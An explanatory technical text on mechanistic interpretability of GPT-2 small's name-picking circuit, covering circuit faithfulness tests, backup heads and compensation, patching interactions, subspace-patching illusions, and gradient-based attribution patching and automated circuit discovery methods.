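| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are missing |

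The backup and negative heads make single measurements hard to trust, because the apparent importance of one head depends on which others are running.

### Three criteria for a circuit

To judge the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit $C$. Each head belongs to the circuit only at the positions where it plays its role, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They set three criteria, using $M$ for the full model.

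*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. The MLP layers stayed intact throughout, so the circuit explains only the role of the attention heads. The model cannot do the task without the MLP layers, since removing every one after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

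A circuit can be faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. If a model has two interchangeable circuits for a task, either one passes the test alone. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when they lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$. There are too many subsets to test them all. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random subsets or a whole class of heads, but it failed when they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to $K$. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, such as 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

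*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to contribute. For each head $v$ there should be some subset $K$ for which restoring $v$ makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Without any S-inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring only head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but this threshold is lenient, since two of the backup heads met it with effects of only about 0.04.

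A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A simpler circuit with 13 heads, which left out all the backup and negative heads, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. But tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, while the larger circuit passed the same tests. The worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Prompts that repeat both names

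If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence. The model then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The result confirms a prediction based on the circuit, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such simple examples without it.

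Under the published rule, however, the model discards every repeated name. When a prompt repeats both names, this should leave the model with none to choose from, but it still usually chose "Mary". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on prompts of this kind and found that it did better than the full model.

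| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The test procedure caused this. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", and the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. In the isolated circuit, these heads therefore cannot signal that "Mary" is also repeated. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit, so the ablation in effect steers the circuit toward the right answer.

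Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with ten more connections for each additional "Mary". When "Mary" occurs twice, adding these connections lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621, or 77% of the model's. The heads generalised well, but the original description of their connections was too narrow.

### Errors that the circuit leaves out

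The model also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts, and the circuit reproduces few of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the model's choice with the circuit's on each prompt. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model 99.5% of the time when the model chose the right name, but only 15.2% of the time when it chose the wrong one. The model errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so this failure hardly affects the faithfulness score, which is an average over all of them.

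They then searched for omitted heads that would recover the errors, and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of a similar structure, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so the larger size alone did not explain the gain.

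Much of the missing information concerned the object being given. Some of the added heads attend to the object, and their output changes how the S-inhibition heads respond to the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information these heads took from the object with what they took when the object in the same prompt was a "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. So the S-inhibition heads and name movers in the published circuit can produce the model's mistakes, but only when they receive input that the circuit had left out. A smaller group of 35 errors depended on the name movers' keys at the correct name, which Wang and colleagues had set aside as unlikely to matter.

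Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters. GPT-2 small failed on 75–93% of their prompts in which someone gave away "the keys", depending on the random set of prompts. They counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote the right name on its own, so some of these failures may be continuations that contain neither name. Their figures are not comparable with the 99.3% from the original study.

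### The same heads in another task

Explaining one sentence type would be of limited use if every task had its own circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether tasks share parts of their circuits in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. They first traced the name task again and found the same main classes of head as in GPT-2 small. One difference was that the negative head in GPT-2 medium attended only to the second "John", so it helped the correct answer by lowering the wrong one.

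The second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Each prompt starts with a solved example. Path patching showed that duplicate-token and induction heads again detect the repeated word, here "pencil", and that mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, three *content gatherer heads* collect information from the question and direct the mover heads' attention towards the right tokens, whereas the S-inhibition heads in the name task steer it away from the wrong ones. The two circuits contain 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) are in both.

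This figure depends on the cut-off, which was the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. But circuits for different tasks don't always overlap like this. According to Merullo and colleagues, a published GPT-2 small circuit for comparing numbers shares almost no heads with the name circuit.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one. The researchers therefore forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative head gave 78.1%.

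This intervention is a good test of the mechanism. If inhibition heads control the mover heads in this task too, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by 8.7% on average, so the link between the two kinds of head, found with names, also worked for colours. The intervention is not a practical way to improve the model, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong.

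### Other wordings, models and languages

The name task has become a standard test case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls it the most-replicated task in circuit-finding research and uses the known head classes to check automated search methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists name movers, S-inhibition heads and a negative head for Pythia-160M, a similar-sized model from another family.

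*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extended the evidence to larger models by studying the task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, it isolated a limited set of directions in the residual stream at the last token, and intervening on them reversed the choice of name. This shows that researchers can isolate and control how all six models represent the choice, but not that the models compute it with the same classes of head.

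Results on varied prompts weaken the case for a single circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote different versions of the task, such as one with three people instead of two and one with single letters instead of names. They extracted a circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on another version. Out of 21 pairs, the circuits worked in both directions in 3, in one direction in 14, and in neither direction in 4. A one-way result may only mean that one mechanism contains the other. The four complete failures, at least one in each model, are stronger evidence that the model solves the two versions differently.

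These failures seem to conflict with the finding that all 26 heads are used again when both names repeat. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) suggest that both results can hold because the same head can respond to different information. Their method traces each prompt separately, finding which earlier components caused each important attention weight and which direction of the residual stream they wrote in.

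In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. Name mover 9.9 took part in both, but its queries received very different signals. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which led 9.9 to attend to that name. When the correct name came first, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead.

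The position signal in the original study was therefore an average over prompts that the model handles in partly different ways. Similarly, the multilingual model mGPT used many of the same heads for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some of the signals between those heads were specific to one language.

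## Backup heads and interactions: the same circuit measured again

Eight of the 26 heads in the name-picking circuit are backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the three main name movers together and looking for other heads whose direct effect on the logit difference then exceeded 2%. They suspected that these heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns to work without them.

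### Compensation in a larger model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer both by direct logit attribution and by ablation, in which they replaced the layer's output with its outputs from other prompts.

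For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, because later layers changed in response. Without those changes, the drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation removes that contribution and may also damage later layers that depend on it. Ablating the attention in layer 18 of 32, for example, made the attention in layer 20 add more to the same answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

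At that rate, ablating an attention layer that adds 2.0 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.6. A layer that adds 1.0 and has no backup would look more important. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it does little harm. They don't know why backups develop without dropout. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that still work when this happens.

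### Four runs for one head

Compensation also distorts the patching of single heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the name-picking circuit again on 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of an ordinary prompt and a three-name prompt built from the same template. They showed that noising and denoising, often used as two versions of one test, measure different quantities.

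Let $Y(p, h)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ but one head has the output it would have on prompt $h$. With $c$ for the ordinary (clean) prompt and $x$ for the three-name (corrupted) one, there are four possible runs, and they give three quantities:

$$\text{own effect} = Y(x,c) - Y(x,x)$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y(c,c) - Y(x,c) - Y(c,x) + Y(x,x)$$

$$\text{noising result} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,x) = \text{own effect} + \text{interaction}$$

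Denoising measures only a head's own effect. The interaction is how much that effect changes when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt.

Name mover 9.9 had an own effect of +2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so noising it gave only +0.294. The table shows four runs that would produce these numbers, assuming a logit difference of 3.5 when everything is clean and 0 when everything is corrupted.

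| Prompt | Output of head 9.9 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | From the ordinary prompt | 3.500 |
| Ordinary | From the three-name prompt | 3.206 |
| Three-name | From the ordinary prompt | 2.575 |
| Three-name | From the three-name prompt | 0.000 |

The names "Mary" and "John" don't occur in the three-name prompt, so head 9.9 is the only head there with information about which of them is correct. On the ordinary prompt, other heads make up for most of the loss of 9.9. Path patching freezes those heads so they can't compensate, which is why Wang and colleagues could still recognise 9.9 as important.

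Much of the compensation seems to come from a negative name mover rather than the backup heads. Head 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 when all three name movers are ablated. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect with or without the ablation. They could still qualify as backups under the original rule, which required a head to have an effect after the ablation, but not a larger one than before. Some other backup heads did change. The effect of head 10.2 grew from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24.

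### Each ranking misses different heads

Researchers often rank heads by a patching score and keep those at the top. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by each measure and compared the top 26 with the published circuit. These are some of the heads that moved most, along with one that didn't move:

| Head | Class | Own effect | Interaction | Noising result | Rank by own effect | Rank by noising |
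|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising underestimates the importance of heads that other heads can compensate for. It even makes name mover 9.6 look harmful, because corrupting that head raises the logit difference.

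Ranking heads by own effect fails for those that act only through other heads. The circuit has nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. Noising puts all nine in the top 26, but ranking by own effect includes only head 5.5. Restoring the output of one of these heads in a three-name prompt does little, because the rest of the model is still processing a prompt with no repeated name, and the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

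### Why removing every head does less damage

Interactions also occur between groups of heads. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on the three-name prompt lowered the logit difference by about 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result was not just an effect of averaging.

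With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. If the two groups worked independently, ablating both should lower it by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual figure is lower by an interaction of 2.52:

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

The small discrepancy is due to rounding. With the circuit removed, ablating the other heads raises the logit difference by 1.08. So the heads outside the circuit help the model choose "Mary" when the circuit is present, but push it towards "John" when the circuit is missing.

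Ablating two components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In another task, GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

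### How large the interaction is

If interactions are small, noising and denoising should rank heads in nearly the same order. In GPT-2 small, the agreement depended on how much the two prompts in each pair differed:

| Task and second prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Singular or plural verbs, with one word changed | 0.996 |
| Name task, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
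| Later years, with the starting year changed to 01 | 0.513 |
| Name task, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

It was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the name task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for this pattern:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^T\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head. Both changes are small when the prompts are similar. The matrix $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation between the four runs. If that computation is linear in its input, $\bar{H}$ and the interaction are both zero.

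The second condition often holds in Tracr models, which are small transformers compiled from known code rather than trained. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and prompt pair. A patching method that works on these models may therefore fail on a trained one.

Choosing very similar prompts doesn't always solve the problem either. When the second prompt swaps the two names, the interaction in the name task nearly disappears, but none of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising.

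Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. In the name task, a negative interaction marks most of the name movers and the backup heads that resemble them. A positive interaction with an own effect near zero marks heads that depend on others, such as the induction heads. The negative name movers have a positive interaction and an own effect well below zero. A large interaction is also a sign that a head's score depends on the chosen prompts and that ranking heads one at a time may miss part of the mechanism.

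This reading worked because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into classes, partly by ablating them in groups. The numbers would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread more evenly over its heads. The own effect also varied so much across prompts that its standard deviation was larger than its average size for 22 of the 26 heads. Still, four runs per head take far less compute than testing every combination, and the results can help researchers choose which combinations to test.

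### How faithful is the circuit?

Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 in these experiments, but by only 0.46 when Wang and colleagues tested the same 26-head circuit. Wang's team used mean ablation instead of outputs from a single other prompt, and limited each circuit head to certain positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that choices like these can change whether the circuit is judged faithful. They started from the original test, in which the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, and varied the ablation method and the score calculation.

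| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit's description | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts in which the correct name comes second | Higher than when it comes first |
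| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The original description specifies connections and token positions, so a test that ablates connections at those positions fits it best. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Because it overshoots this much, the circuit is not an accurate copy of the model, even though it does the task well.

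The choice in the last row of the table, whether to average before or after dividing, can change the score a great deal. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the separate percentages, 87.5% and 500%, gives 294%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even among the middle half of the prompts, scores varied by as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

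Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. With mean ablation, the circuit only has to choose between names, but with zero ablation it also has to include the heads that signal that a name should come next. They make the same point with a Tracr model that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its attention heads uses position information that is the same in every text, so patching from another text leaves this information intact, while zero ablation removes it. Whether the connection carrying it belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even though the model's program is known.

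They recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail researchers use to describe it, reporting the exact ablation, and checking the worst cases as well as the average.

### Patching a single direction

Replacing a head's whole output can be too coarse, because one vector may hold several pieces of information. In *subspace patching*, researchers replace only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ changes the vector $u_B$ to

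$$u_B + (v \cdot u_A - v \cdot u_B)\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the chosen direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The number reaches the output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds it but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero without patching. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the intended effect even though $h_3$ still holds the old number, because the difference in $h_1$ has made $h_2$ nonzero,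 which never happens when the network runs normally.

MLP layers have many dimensions in which this effect can arise. In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP reduces 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector do not affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the position signal in the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it changes the answer as intended. They searched the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the circuit, and the residual stream after that layer, which must carry the signal. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference, where 100% would mean the two names have equal logits on average.

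| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part for the MLP is whatever does not affect its output. For the residual stream, the researchers removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. The residual-stream direction passed the test and closely matched the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the right answer.

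The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing didn't find them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost disappeared. An edit can therefore work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

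### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues called such results an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test would also reject good explanations. In the toy network, $h_3$ is clearly the right direction, but part of it lies in a combination of $h_2$ and $h_3$ that cancels in the output. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect. Wu and colleagues see the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units.

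They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by about half without changing the answer, as it does when the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment: patching changed 4% of answers for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. For factual recall, they objected that Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction might not work for any other pair.

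The objection to the test is sound, and a direction that loses its effect without its disconnected part may still be a real one. But two other results also count against the MLP. Patching the whole MLP vector failed, and in another experiment the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which left no learned mechanism to discover. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect as large as the 4.2% would be enough to change the answer.

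Both groups found the signal in the residual stream, and they disagree mainly about what a successful patch elsewhere means. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### States the model would never produce

No input to the toy network can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching often creates such states. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching coordinates can produce states outside the natural region for almost any shape of region except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested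 three common methods, including distributed alignment search, on language models, and each produced states measurably different from natural ones.

Patching whole heads can also create a residual stream state that never occurs naturally. The model produces the inserted output on one prompt, but patching adds it to the outputs of other heads on a different prompt.

An unnatural state is harmless if it differs only in ways that the rest of the network ignores, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, with one unit that stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state makes the network answer A, as intended. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the answer changes only because the normally zero unit switches on. A researcher who looked only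 at the answers would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal route to A. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives A in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others, so a test in too few contexts would miss the problem.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the direction, which pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. But a patched state close to natural ones may still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up this problem and points out that researchers don't know which patches in a real network succeed for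 the right reason, so they have no known answers to check a test against.

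## Patching at scale: gradient estimates and automated circuit search

Running GPT-2 small four times for each of its 144 heads takes little compute, but exact patching soon becomes impractical in larger models. Every component at every position needs its own forward pass, or run of the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B reading a 1,024-token prompt, where patching each MLP neuron at each position would take 2.7 billion runs.

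*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

### Deriving the estimate

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ its activation on the corrupted one. Let $L(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of that activation, with the rest of the input unchanged. Exact noising measures

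$$\Delta = L(a') - L(a)$$

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $L$ with the straight line that touches it at $a$:

$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\nabla L(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{\Delta} = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla L(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(a)$ measures how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of $a$. One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If a patch would change an activation by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3.

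The estimate is exact when the rest of the model responds linearly, and poor when the curve bends between $a$ and $a'$.

### Saturated attention

Softmax bends sharply. If a patch changes only one key, the attention weight at that position is a sigmoid function of its score $s$, measured relative to the other positions:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

If the patch moves $s$ from 6 to −6, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of only −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03. Attribution patching can therefore miss a key that controls nearly all of a head's attention.

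Kramár and colleagues fix this in a version called AtP\*. For each patched query or key, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. If each unit of attention weight adds 2 to the logit difference, the estimate in the example changes from −0.06 to −0.995 × 2 = −1.99. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP\* also deals with cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total effect shrinks to 0.01. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

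Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because researchers usually patch only the top-ranked components exactly afterwards, which exposes any that ranked too high but not those that ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large an effect a missed component could have. In their tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the other methods they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them.

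*Integrated gradients* is a more general remedy. It averages the gradient at several points along the way from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla L(a_k)$$

In the sigmoid example, the slopes at 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5 average 0.080, which gives an estimated change of −0.96, close to the true −0.995. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this method for internal components. One moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and computes the gradients for all components together. The other moves the component's own activation, which takes more runs because researchers must do it layer by layer.

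### Errors from the rest of the network

Softmax saturation affects queries and keys. For whole heads and MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from further downstream. They write the error as the next term of the Taylor expansion plus a remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H\,\delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = a'-a$$

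The Hessian $H$ describes how the logit difference (or another output measure) curves as the activation changes, including the response of all later layers. Across three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

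The full matrix would be enormous, but one extra backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, which is all the formula needs. Zhang and Wang use it to calculate a *reliability score*, the size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^T H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore useful for deciding what to recheck, but it doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong.

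In the sigmoid example, adding the second-order term changes the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21. This is still far from the true change of −0.995, because the curve's shape near 6 barely reflects the drop farther along. Splitting the change into five steps and applying the correction at each one gives −0.99. The table shows Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads and other components. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

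| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too slow |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, most of the error remained even after five steps. The method's main advantage over integrated gradients is speed. Running integrated gradients separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task in the 8-billion-parameter model.

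Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, a previous-token head in the name-picking circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it only 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and a correction raised it to 12th.

A few exact measurements can also reveal errors that many components share. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, this gave an average error 17–26% lower than using the same compute to patch the top-ranked components exactly. Across many prompts for one task, estimates for the same components tend to be wrong in the same direction. For factual recall, a correction learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75–79%. They tested the single-prompt version on models with up to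 32 billion parameters.

### From edge-by-edge pruning to a single ranking

A circuit search also has to find the connections between components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), automates the backward search that Wang and colleagues did by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them:

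1. Start with the whole graph and visit the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
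5. Continue until every remaining node has been visited.

When GPT-2 small had to complete a war's end date with a year after the war began, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC's results depend on the threshold and the corrupted prompts, and in one experiment also on the order in which it tried the edges. On two Tracr models, it recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations.

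ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tries. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these passes with gradient estimates. Their method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), has two steps:

1. For each edge, multiply the change in what the sending component writes by the gradient at the receiving component's input, and average the size of the result over many prompt pairs.
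2. Rank the edges and keep the top $k$.

EAP can't use the KL divergence as its measure. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference instead.

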